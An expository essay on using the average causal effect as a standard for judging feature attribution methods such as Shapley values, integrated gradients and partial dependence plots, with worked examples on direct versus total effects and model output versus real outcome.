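# The average causal effect as a standard for feature attributions

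## Feature attributions, interventions and the average causal effect

A feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model, called a feature, a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 30%, compared with 10% for the average applicant. An attribution divides the 20-point difference among the features, giving perhaps 12 points to a low income, 10 to a short credit history and −2 to a steady job. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the user's question as which features mattered, and by how much. Engineers ask this to find out whether a model has learned a real pattern or a coincidence in its training data. Auditors ask it because the fairness of a decision can depend on why the model reached it.

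The 10% in the example is the baseline, the reference the method compares the prediction with. Common choices are an input of all zeros, the average input or a sample of real inputs, and different baselines give different attributions. Many methods also satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to exactly the difference between the prediction and the baseline, as 12, 10 and −2 add up to 20.

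Dozens of methods produce such numbers, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so better software will not remove all the disagreement.

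Such a disagreement is hard to settle by examining the attributions alone. If an attribution highlights a feature that makes no sense to an expert, the attribution method may be at fault, or the model may really have learned to use that feature. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, regard the impossibility of telling these apart as a central obstacle to designing attribution methods for black-box networks. Axioms, which are provable properties of a method such as completeness, do not settle the disagreement either. According to Sarpong and Commey, asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

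An external standard for attributions has to be a quantity that one can define, and at least sometimes measure, without computing any attribution. The average causal effect is a natural candidate. It is the difference in average output between setting the feature to one value and setting it to another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat attribution as a causal question because it is usually defined in terms of the effect of an input on the output.

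Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, object to judging all methods by a single standard. A feature can be irrelevant in several senses: it may have no statistical association with the outcome, it may add nothing to predictive accuracy, the model's formula may ignore it, or changing it may have no effect. They would judge each method against the sense of irrelevance it targets. That seems right as a rule for comparing methods. But people often read an attribution causally whatever its method targets, and Sarpong and Commey count this confusion among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. The average causal effect tests whether that causal reading is correct, and a method that fails the test may still answer a different question well.

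### Seeing and doing

Causal effects need their own notation because ordinary conditional probability does not distinguish between observing a feature's value and setting it. P(Y|A=a) is the distribution of Y among the cases where A happens to equal a. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to represent setting the value. P(Y|do(A=a)) is the distribution Y would have if someone fixed A at a in every case, regardless of what normally determines A. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain that conditioning only narrows the focus to a subset of cases, while intervening changes the system itself.

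A feature can predict an outcome without having any effect on it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the outcome causes the feature. The barometer on an espresso machine gives a good idea of the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to zero does not change the pressure. In *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*, the feature is stained fingers and the outcome is lung cancer. Stained fingers predict cancer because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing them clean does not reduce the risk.

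For the exact definition, Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, starts from a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and from random background factors U. A small model M might have a variable Z that influences A, and A in turn might influence Y:

Z = g(U₁), A = h(Z, U₂), Y = k(A, U₃)

The intervention do(A=a) replaces the equation for A with A = a and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(Y|do(A=a)) is then the ordinary distribution of Y in the altered model. In the causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to their effects, the intervention removes every arrow into A and keeps the arrows out of it. If the background factors are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, and the intervention removes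 the factor for A.

If nothing in the graph causes A, there is no arrow to remove, and P(Y|do(A=a)) equals P(Y|A=a). A randomised experiment creates this situation because only the randomisation determines A. In other cases the two distributions may differ. The interventional distribution varies with a only if A is a cause of Y, which is the property that matters for judging attributions and which the observational distribution lacks.

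### From a distribution to an effect

P(Y|do(A=1)) is not yet an effect. It is a whole distribution, for one setting of A, and by itself it leaves open whether A matters. If 83% of patients would recover with everyone on a drug, the drug may still be useless, or even harmful, depending on how many would recover without it. An effect is a contrast between two such distributions. Pearl mentions the difference between their means and the ratio of their means, and adds that the variance or any other parameter may enter the comparison. The average causal effect, or ACE, is the difference between the means. For a binary feature it is

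ACE = E[Y|do(A=1)] − E[Y|do(A=0)]

and if Y is binary too, each expectation is simply the probability that Y equals 1.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell compute the average causal effect (ACE) of a drug in a population of 700 patients. The recovery rate would be 0.832 if everyone took the drug and 0.7818 if nobody did, so the ACE is 0.0502, or about five extra recoveries per hundred patients. Directly comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not would suggest that it does harm, because in this population gender influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. An estimate based only on association can therefore be wrong in sign as well as size.

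A feature with many values offers no single pair of settings to compare. The general formula is

ACE(a, a′) = E[Y|do(A=a)] − E[Y|do(A=a′)]

and whoever uses it has to pick the reference setting a′. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead subtract the average of E[Y|do(A=a)] over all settings a. By default they give every value in the feature's range equal weight. Where domain knowledge suggests other weights, or one meaningful reference point, they allow for those as well. For a binary feature this version compares do(A=1) with the midpoint between the two settings, which halves the number and keeps its sign.

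If the expected output is the same at every value of a feature, the ACE is zero at every value. But an ACE of zero at one value does not show that the feature has no effect. Suppose the expected output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as A goes from 0 to 1. The average over all values is 0.5, so the ACE at A=0.5, measured against that average, is zero even though A affects the output. A feature therefore has no average effect only if its ACE is zero at every value. Raskutti and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a causally irrelevant feature leaves the entire distribution of Y unchanged, not just its mean.

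### Two features and three causal graphs

A small example makes the gap between seeing and doing exact. Let A and B be binary features, each equal to 1 half the time, that agree with probability 0.9. Both are 1 with probability 0.45, both are 0 with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05. The model outputs B and ignores A:

f(A, B) = B

Y is here the model's output f, and no outcome in the real world comes into it.

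In observational data, the output is 1 in 90% of the cases with A=1 (0.45 out of 0.50) and in 10% of the cases with A=0. Several causal structures could produce these same figures. A may cause B, where A is a fair coin and B copies it nine times in ten and otherwise takes the opposite value. B may cause A in the same way, with B as the coin and A as the copy. Or A and B may have a common cause C, an unrecorded fair coin, where B always equals C and A copies C nine times in ten.

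The intervention do(A=1) sets A to 1 from outside. If A causes B, the joint distribution is P(A)·P(B|A), and the intervention removes only P(A). B still copies A by the same rule, so the output B is 1 with probability 0.9 after do(A=1) and 0.1 after do(A=0). If B causes A, the joint distribution is P(B)·P(A|B), and the intervention removes P(A|B). This leaves P(B), so B is 1 with probability 0.5 whichever value A is set to. The same is true if A and B have a common cause C, because the intervention cuts A off from C while B still copies C.

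| | A causes B | B causes A | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs equal to 1 among cases with A=1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of output 1 after do(A=1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of output 1 after do(A=0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ACE of A on the output | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| ACE of B on the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No amount of data on A, B and f is enough to determine whether 0.8 or 0 is correct. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that two different causal models can generate the same joint distribution, so the effect of an intervention depends on the causal model and cannot be determined from the distribution alone. One needs to know the graph or run an experiment.

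*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with continuous features. In one version, a model takes season and temperature as inputs but uses only temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Season influences temperature, so it affects the prediction, like A in the case where A causes B. In another version, the model predicts hotel occupancy and uses only season. Temperature does not influence season, so intervening on temperature would not change the prediction. The observed relation between the two features can be the same in both versions.

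The model's formula does not contain A, so the 0.8 in the table is A's indirect effect through B. Whether an attribution should credit A with such an effect is a separate dispute.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Features take the place of players. Begin with no feature known, add the features one at a time in some order, and note by how much the value of the game changes when feature i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

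φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the set of all n features and S is the coalition of features that joined before i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features the formula shrinks to

φ_A = ½ [v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({A, B}) − v({B})]

The formula does not specify the value function v, which assigns a value to the model's output when only the features in S are known. Three choices of v are common. Here x_S denotes the known values and X_R the remaining features.

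- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where the remaining features keep their ordinary distribution.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the remaining features vary as they do among cases that share the known values.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where the remaining features respond to the known ones as the causal graph prescribes.

Marginal and conditional values are the same if the features are independent; otherwise they generally differ for the same prediction. The names can be confusing because much of the literature calls the marginal version "interventional". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain the reasoning behind that name in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*: intervening on one input of an algorithm leaves its other inputs unchanged. Heskes and colleagues use "causal" only for the version in which one feature can change another in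 the world. With their value function, the term v({A}) − v(∅) is the causal effect of setting A to its value, compared with leaving everything as it is. The other half of the formula adds what A contributes once B is fixed, so even a causal Shapley value generally doesn't equal the ACE.

Integrated gradients do without a value function, and without any distribution of the features. The method starts at a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages along the way how steeply the output responds to feature i:

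IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and f has to be differentiable almost everywhere.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticise integrated gradients using the function f(a, b) = a·b and the baseline (2, 2). On the way to the input (3, 5), the slope in the direction of a is b, which rises from 2 to 5 and averages 3.5. Since a moves by 1, its attribution is 3.5. The attribution of b is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, and the two add up to 11, the difference between 15 and 4. For the input (3, 100), the attributions are 51 for a and 245 for b, although a moved from 2 to 3 in both cases. They call this misleading because the attribution of a depends on the value of b. The ACE of a averages over b, so it is the same for both inputs.

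The criticism is only partly convincing. With b at 100, one more unit of a does add 100 to the output, and an explanation of that single case may well reflect it. Many attributions explain one prediction rather than the population that an average effect describes. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), for example, uses causal graphs and interventions, but its stated goal is local attribution, not estimating effects in a population.

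### The zero property and the sign property

Effects and attributions are different kinds of number, so comparing their sizes directly would be unfair. In the graph where A causes B, the prediction for a case with A=1 and B=1 is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Setting A to 1 raises the expected output to 0.4 above that average, and setting B to 1 raises it to 0.5 above. The two effects add up to 0.9, while a complete attribution must sum to 0.5. The effects have a larger total because A works through B, and each effect counts the whole change that its own intervention produces. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) handles this mismatch by comparing how attributions and effects rank the features instead of comparing their raw values.

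A more modest standard has two requirements. The first, the zero property, is that a feature with no causal effect gets an attribution of zero. A nonzero attribution then implies that changing the feature between some pair of settings would change the expected output. In the example, A must get zero if B causes A or if the two have a common cause. If A causes B, the zero property does not constrain A's attribution.

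The sign property requires a feature's attribution to be positive when its value in the given case raises the expected output above the baseline, and negative when that value lowers it. If A causes B, the ACE of A is +0.8, but in a case with A=0, A's attribution should be negative because the expected output under do(A=0) is 0.1, below the average of 0.5. The attribution and the effect must also use the same baseline. If an outcome improves up to a dose of 10 mg and then declines, a dose of 20 mg may be better than none but worse than 10 mg, so the sign of its effect depends on which of the two is the baseline.

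## Which effect the attribution should follow

The zero property and the sign property compare an attribution with a feature's effect, but a feature can have more than one effect. It may change the model's output, the real outcome that the model is meant to predict, or both. It may also act directly or by changing other features. One of these effects can be zero while another is large, so whether an attribution meets the standard depends on which effect one chooses.

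### Model output and real outcome

Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, give the prediction and the outcome separate nodes in the causal graph. They start with the graph of the real world, which contains the features and the outcome Y. Then they add the prediction, Ŷ, and draw an arrow to it from every feature that the model uses. These arrows describe the software, so a feature can have an arrow to Ŷ even if it has no influence on Y.

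Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain infection, and that fever occurs in 90% of the infected and 10% of the others. An accurate model with fever as its only input predicts a 50% risk of infection for patients with a fever and about 1% for those without. The infection causes the fever, which in turn causes the model's prediction. If someone gave every patient a fever, the average prediction would rise to 50%, but the share of infected patients would stay at 10%. The ACE of fever is therefore 0.49 on the model's output and zero on the infection.

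Blöbaum and Shimizu point out that if none of the other variables causes the outcome, interventions on the features can change the prediction but never the outcome. They expect the effect on the prediction and the effect on the outcome to agree if the model's features are exactly the direct causes of the outcome. Most models don't meet that condition, because developers choose features for accuracy, and a consequence of the outcome often predicts it very well.

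### Changing an input without changing the world

Janzing and colleagues choose the model's output, and they draw a further conclusion about how to intervene. Their argument has three premises:

1. An attribution explains a computation. The inputs of the computation cause its output, and Y stands for that output, not for anything in the outside world.
2. The value that a program receives is distinct from the property it records. A loan applicant has an income, and the program has an income field. The two normally agree, but someone can type another number into the field without making the applicant richer or poorer.
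3. Changing one field leaves the other fields as they are. An applicant's income may influence her savings, but the income field has no influence on the savings field.

It follows that when someone sets the inputs in S to the values x_S, the remaining inputs X_R keep their usual joint distribution:

E[Y|do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why Janzing and colleagues regard marginal Shapley values as causally justified. The only causal knowledge their argument requires is that the inputs cause the output, and separating fields from real properties lets them stay agnostic about everything else. Sarpong and Commey seem to misread this justification when they describe it as depending on a correctly specified causal graph.

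In the two-feature example, the model outputs B and ignores A. Typing a 1 into the field for A doesn't change the field for B, so the output stays the same and the ACE of A is zero in all three causal graphs. The earlier figure of 0.8, for the graph where A causes B, came from intervening on the real property A, which changes the real property B.

The premises are hard to dispute as a description of software, but there is disagreement over whether people who ask for an explanation are asking about input fields. In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) accept that an ordinary neural network has no connections among its inputs, so it can show only effects that don't pass through other features. They object that such explanations may misrepresent how the features work in reality, and they propose building the missing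 connections into the network. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* takes a similar position. It still treats Y as the model's output, but it requires an attribution to capture a feature's whole effect on that output, including its effect through other features. Changing one field alone can also produce combinations of values that never occur in practice, which complicates the measurement.

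Some papers present the dispute as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that marginal Shapley values are true to the model because they give credit only to features the model uses, and that conditional Shapley values are true to the data because they consider the model's behaviour only under the correlations among the inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applications with real data to argue that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose.

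An attribution can, however, be true to the data without respecting causal relations. Correlations have no direction, so in the two-feature example, conditional Shapley values give A the same credit whether A causes B or B causes A. Someone who wants explanations to respect causes would credit A only if A causes B.

### Total and direct effects

The 0.8 is the total effect of A on the output, meaning the effect through all paths together. To find the direct effect, one sets A and also prevents the other features from responding. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, base their attributions on an ideal experiment of this kind, in which the experimenter fixes every other feature at a chosen value while changing A. With a single other feature B, fixed at b, the result is the controlled direct effect:

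E[Y|do(A=1), do(B=b)] − E[Y|do(A=0), do(B=b)]

Since the model's output is B, both terms equal b and the difference is zero. For the indirect effect, Reddy and colleagues keep A at its reference value and let the features that A influences take the values they would have if A changed. In the example, the indirect effect accounts for the whole 0.8, because the output depends only on B.

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This holds if the features contribute to the output separately, but it can fail if they interact. Let A cause B as before, and let the model output the product A·B. The total effect of A is 0.9. The direct effect, from changing A while B keeps the distribution it has under A=0, is only 0.1. The indirect effect, from changing B's distribution while A stays at 0, is zero because the product is always zero. The remaining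 0.8 arises only when A and B change together, so it cannot be assigned to either path alone.

Janzing and colleagues intervene on fields. If no field can influence another, this gives a field's direct effect on the output, averaged over the usual values of the other fields. Finding the total effect requires an intervention on the real property and a causal graph showing which other properties change as a result.

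The choice between the direct and the total effect can reverse the sign of an attribution. Blöbaum and Shimizu describe a classifier that labels patients as healthy or sick and gives a large coefficient to the dose of a medicine. Someone relying on that coefficient might raise the dose to get a patient classified as healthy, but a higher dose may also raise heart rate and blood pressure and do harm. As an invented example, suppose the model's health score rises by 2 points per unit of medicine and falls by 3 points per unit of heart rate, and each unit of medicine raises heart rate by one unit. The medicine's direct effect on the score is then +2 and its total effect is −1, so a positive attribution for a high dose has the right sign only if attributions should follow the direct effect.

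One argument for the total effect is that, unlike the direct effect, it doesn't depend on how detailed the causal graph is. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with an image classifier and the feature "young". If the graph contains no other feature, the whole effect of youth on the prediction counts as direct. If it also includes grey hair and glasses, part of the effect becomes indirect. If it includes every visible physical feature, no direct effect is left.

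This is less of a problem for a model with a fixed list of inputs, because the list determines what counts as direct. But the direct effect still changes with the list. Suppose engineers remove B from the inputs of the example and train a new model to predict B from A alone. Its best possible outputs are 0.9 for A=1 and 0.1 for A=0. The direct effect of A rises from 0 to 0.8 although nothing in the world has changed, while the total effect is 0.8 for both models.

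Some questions need both effects. Reddy and colleagues discuss a model that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. They argue that for the model to be fair, socioeconomic status should have no direct effect on the prediction, though it may have an indirect one through education and job role. The total effect alone could not reveal a violation. *CAFÉ* (2025) separates the effects to test machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data or features from a trained model. It uses a feature's total effect to check whether any influence remains, and the direct effect, together with separate measurements for particular groups of dependent features, to help locate that influence.

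### When a model's effects are also effects in the world

A direct effect on the output is easy to obtain, since one only has to run the model twice. It would be convenient if it also revealed the direct effect on the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, set out conditions under which it does. They consider binary features. For a case whose other features have the values x′, they compute

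P(y|A=1, x′) − P(y|A=0, x′)

where y means Y=1 and the model supplies both probabilities. The average over all cases is the average model intervention effect, or AMIE. In the two-feature example the AMIE of A is 0 and that of B is 1.

Cheng and colleagues call the AMIE associational, whereas Janzing and colleagues would call the same number the effect of an intervention. Both descriptions are right because they refer to different outcomes. The AMIE is always an effect on the model's output, but in general it is not an effect on the world. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Switching sales from low to high raises the number of drownings the model predicts, but selling more ice cream does not cause people to drown.

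Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The model reproduces the conditional probabilities P(Y|X) in the data exactly.
- The data are faithful to the causal graph, which means that variables are independent in the data exactly where the graph implies it.
- No relevant variable is unobserved.
- No feature is a consequence of Y.

Under these conditions, the features include every direct cause of Y, and no hidden variable can distort the comparison. Observing a full set of feature values then gives the same probability for Y as setting them, so the AMIE equals the average controlled direct effect on the real outcome. The ice cream example violates the third condition. If the model also took the weather as an input, and hot weather explained the whole association, the AMIE of ice cream sales would be zero.

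According to the theorem, the AMIE of a feature is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of Y. The "only if" half is correct. If A is not a direct cause, then Y is independent of A given all the other features, so the two predictions agree in every case and the AMIE is zero. The proof of the "if" half shows only that the predictions differ in some cases, and differences of opposite sign can cancel in the average. Suppose that B causes A, with the usual agreement of 0.9, and that both cause Y. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the probability of Y from 0.2 to 0.6 when B=0, and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 when B=1. All four conditions hold and A is a direct cause, but its AMIE is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. So an AMIE of zero does not rule out a direct cause, though a non-zero AMIE is evidence of one.

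The theorem is attractive because it requires little causal knowledge. One has to know that each feature comes before the outcome, but not how the features influence one another. A biologist, for example, may know that gene activity leads to the production of a protein without knowing which genes regulate which. The theorem also requires that every relevant variable be observed, which is harder to satisfy, and Cheng and colleagues relax this requirement. When a direct cause is hidden, the data may still contain one of its causes, which they call an "activator", or one of its effects, which they call a "proxy". Both have a non-zero AMIE, and Cheng and colleagues accept both as substitutes for the hidden cause.

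Accepting proxies is reasonable if the aim is to check whether a model has picked up the right information, but the attributions then lose their causal interpretation. If hot weather directly causes both ice cream sales and drownings and nobody records the weather, ice cream sales are a proxy in this sense. A nonzero attribution to ice cream sales for drownings would then be a success under the relaxed theorem, although the introduction of the same paper presents it as a failure. The zero property requires that attribution to be zero.

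Hidden causes can also give a non-zero AMIE to features that are not substitutes. For instance, a feature that influences a proxy becomes informative about the hidden cause once the model holds the proxy fixed. Cheng and colleagues point out that a simple test can catch this error, because such a feature is independent of Y on its own. The test misses errors from some more complicated paths through hidden variables.

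To check the theorems, Cheng and colleagues generated random causal graphs with 40, 60 or 80 variables, drew 10,000 cases from each and trained logistic regressions and random forests on them. They then compared the features with non-zero AMIEs with the true direct causes.

| Situation | Agreement with the true direct causes |
|---|---|
| No hidden variables | mostly 93–99% |
| Hidden variables, but every hidden direct cause has an activator or proxy | 84–99% |
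| Hidden direct causes without activator or proxy | 69–86% |

The percentages in the second row count activators and proxies as correct. The printed formula for agreement divides the size of the union of the two sets of features by the number of true causes, which could never give less than 100%. The formula presumably should use the intersection, so that it measures the percentage of true causes with a non-zero AMIE. Even then, a method that gave every feature a non-zero number would score 100%, so the experiments provide little evidence about false positives, which the zero property rules out.

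A further test used a simulated car insurance dataset in which the direct causes of a claim's cost are the damage to the car, its value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. For the logistic regression, the six largest AMIEs were all for categories of damage and theft. For the random forest, two categories of accident severity, which is not a direct cause, ranked fourth and fifth, ahead of theft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an expert who knows the direct causes could use such a difference to choose between two equally accurate models. The test also shows that the attributions depend heavily on the model reproducing the probabilities exactly. Even in the logistic regression, the absence of an accident had an AMIE of 0.063, almost the same as the 0.065 for theft.

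### Features that are consequences of the outcome

The fourth condition, that no feature is a consequence of Y, excludes a large class of useful models. A diagnostic model, for example, predicts a disease from symptoms, which don't cause it. If attributions follow effects on the real outcome, every symptom must get an attribution of zero.

No complete attribution can meet this requirement. In the infection example, the prediction for a patient with a fever is 40 points above the 10% baseline, and completeness requires the attributions to add up to 40. Fever is the only input, so it must receive all 40 points. Adding a cough and a rash as inputs would not help if the infection causes those too, because each attribution would still have to be zero while completeness required a non-zero total. The model is not at fault, since fever is good evidence of infection and a model that ignored it would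 be worse.

Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving consequences of the outcome out of the model, and they expect domain experts to recognise them easily. This would remove every input from a model that diagnoses from symptoms alone. They also mention another interpretation of the outcome, which suits some diagnostic data better. In image classification, they take Y to be the label that someone assigned after looking at the image, so the content of the image is a cause of Y. Similarly, in medical records, symptoms influence Y if the labels are diagnoses by doctors who took the symptoms into account, but not if the labels are laboratory results. The same model with the same inputs can therefore meet or fail the standard depending on where its training labels came from.

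Taking Y to be the model's output removes this difficulty. Fever raises the output, so an attribution of +40 points is correctly non-zero and has the right sign. Meeting the standard then shows only that the model responds to fever in the direction the attribution indicates. The model's output seems the better default for judging attribution methods in general, since an attribution explains a prediction, and nobody should expect it to make up for a lack of knowledge about the disease.

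### Which question calls for which effect

The right effect depends on what the user wants to do with the attribution.

| Question | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on this input? (debugging) | Model output | Direct |
| What could a person change to get a different decision? (recourse) | Model output | Total |
| What would change the outcome itself? (treatment, policy, science) | Real outcome | Total |
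| Which variables act on the outcome without going through the others? (scientific mechanism) | Real outcome | Direct |

Debugging concerns the software, so the argument of Janzing and colleagues applies in full. An engineer wants to know about any input the model relies on, especially one it shouldn't have. *FADO* (2026) reports that, on data from a randomised marketing experiment, TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees, highlighted a feature that leaked the outcome. This is a useful warning for an engineer, but a marketing manager who acted on that feature would waste money. *FADO* likewise says that predictive attributions identify the features a model uses, while causal attributions identify the features to intervene on.

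A person seeking recourse changes something about her life rather than a single input to a program, so the rest of her data may change too. Blöbaum and Shimizu measured how much this matters in 1,000 simulated causal graphs with 70 variables each. They calculated how far to change one feature so that a classifier would assign new cases to a desired class. When the calculation ignored the feature's influence on the other features, only about 68% of the cases ended up in that class, no matter how high the target was. When it included that influence, the share kept rising with the target. With real data on cars, the calculation that included the influence gave four cylinders for a predicted 30 miles per gallon and eight for 15. The one that ignored it gave negative or absurdly large numbers of cylinders.

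Recourse can succeed without improving the real outcome. An applicant may change something that is only a sign of reliability, and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. She has what she wanted, but the lender has reason to care about the effect on repayment. A patient needs the real outcome to improve, because a better prediction does not help if the disease remains.

Scientific questions are about the real outcome, and here attributions can lead to the most serious errors. Sarpong and Commey found three kinds of claim in published applied work: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. They warn that no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong additional assumptions.

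For methods that work by changing inputs, the first claim is close to what Janzing and colleagues defend, provided that "caused" refers to the software. The second is wrong even about the software, because it confuses an attribution with a slope. In a linear model where a feature has coefficient 3 and a value 2 units above its mean, the marginal Shapley value is 6, but raising the feature by one unit raises the prediction by 3. The third is about the world, and supporting it would require something like the four conditions of Cheng and colleagues. It would be false in the infection example, where fever receives all of the attribution but has no effect on whether the patient is infected.

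## How the effect is measured

Anyone who can run a model can measure an input's direct effect on the model's output. Measuring the total effect also requires a causal graph of the features, and measuring the effect on the real outcome requires an experiment or assumptions that substitute for one.

### Changing one column of the data

The following procedure measures the direct effect of changing A from a′ to a:

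1. Take a dataset of real inputs, with one row for each case.
2. Write a into the column for A in every row and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on every row and average the outputs.
4. Do the same with a′ in the column for A.
5. Subtract the average for a′ from the average for a.

With n rows, and bᵢ for the other features in row i, the result is

ACE(a, a′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(a, bᵢ) − f(a′, bᵢ)]

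In an observational study, a hidden factor might influence both A and the outcome and distort the comparison. Zhao (2024) points out in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"* that this cannot happen with a model's output, because the output depends only on the inputs.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 for many values of A gives a curve of average output against A, called the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. The ACE is the difference in height between two points on this curve. The height at a is also the marginal value function v({A}) for a case with A=a. Zhao and Hastie (2019) explain in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the curve is attractive because it has exactly the shape of A's term when the output is the sum of a term for A and a term for the other features.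 The average output among cases that really have A=a doesn't have this property, because the other features also differ between cases with different values of A.

The direct effect depends on which rows go into the average. In the earlier example, where A causes B and the model outputs A·B, the direct effect was 0.1, averaged over the rows that originally had A=0. Averaging over all rows gives a direct effect of 0.5, because B is 1 in half of them.

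### Letting the other features respond

In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) prove that a partial dependence plot always shows a direct effect on the model's output, averaged over the rows of the dataset. To show the total effect, they replace step 2 of the procedure. After setting A to a in a row, they use a causal model of the features to calculate what the row's other features would have been. The row's background factors stay the same, so only features that A influences can change. They then run the predictive model on the altered rows and average the outputs as before. The causal model must cover A and the features it influences, but it doesn't need to include the real outcome.

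Their main example has parental income P, school funding F and graduates' average starting salary S, with the equations

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the salary equation perfectly and predicts F − P². Raising P from 0.5 to 1 with F fixed lowers the prediction by 0.75. But this increase in P also causes F to rise by 1.75 on average, so the total effect on the prediction is +1. A partial dependence plot would show the decrease of 0.75, while a causal dependence plot would show the total increase of 1.

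A trained model may not have learned the equation. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from this simulation, its partial dependence curve rose with parental income, although the true direct effect of parental income on salary is negative. The curve correctly described the forest's predictions but not the effect in the simulation.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Loftus and colleagues also tested the difference on measurements of proteins in human cells. They trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein, p44/42, from the levels of others. When they held the other inputs fixed, the prediction fell as the level of the protein PKA rose, and a plot of SHAP values showed the same decline. When they used a published causal graph to let the proteins downstream of PKA respond, the prediction rose with PKA instead.

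### Inputs that cannot occur

Changing one column can produce rows unlike any real case. Drivers in France have a bonus-malus score, which starts at 100 and takes years to change much, so an 18-year-old with a score of 50 is very rare. If someone sets the score to 50 in every row, the model must predict claims for many such drivers, although the training data contained hardly any. Critics object that the outputs for these rows reflect how the model happens to extrapolate, and that the average shouldn't depend on them.

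Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, studies an extreme case. Let B follow a standard normal distribution, and let A be 1 if B is positive and 0 otherwise. With his coefficients set to 1 and his constant to 0, the model is

f(A, B) = B + A·B

This is a linear spline, a line whose slope changes from 1 for negative B to 2 for positive B. B cannot be positive when A=0 or negative when A=1, but measuring the effect of A requires the model's output for those combinations.

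A program that computes the formula extrapolates along straight lines. It outputs 2B when A is set to 1 in every row and B when A is set to 0. Both average zero, so the effect of A is zero. A finely divided decision tree that splits the data on A first and then on B can match the formula as closely as one likes for every input that can occur. But its branch for A=1 was fitted only to positive values of B, so it gives all negative values the output it learned for the smallest positive ones, which is about 0. The tree's average output is then about 0.8 with A=1 and −0.4 with A=0, so the effect of A is about 1.2.

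The attributions differ just as much. For a case with B=−2 and A=0, Rozenfeld's formulas give A a marginal Shapley value of +0.30 in the first program and −0.90 in the tree. He adds that another tree could fit the data equally well without using A, and A's attribution would then be zero. A's attribution can therefore be positive, negative or zero across three models that make practically the same predictions for all possible cases.

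Those who defend changing one input at a time can reply that these are three different programs, because they would return different outputs if someone typed in an impossible combination. An auditor may want to know that, since data entry errors occur and a model may later be applied to a different population. This reply follows from the argument of Janzing and colleagues that an attribution explains a computation. The main alternative, conditional Shapley values, avoids impossible inputs, but Rozenfeld himself rejects it because it treats correlations as causal. Sarpong and Commey add that it requires estimating the joint distribution of many features given the others.

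The defence is correct about the software. But the 1.2 in the example comes entirely from impossible rows, so it does not show how the model treats real cases. It makes sense to check how many of the altered rows resemble real ones before relying on a measured effect.

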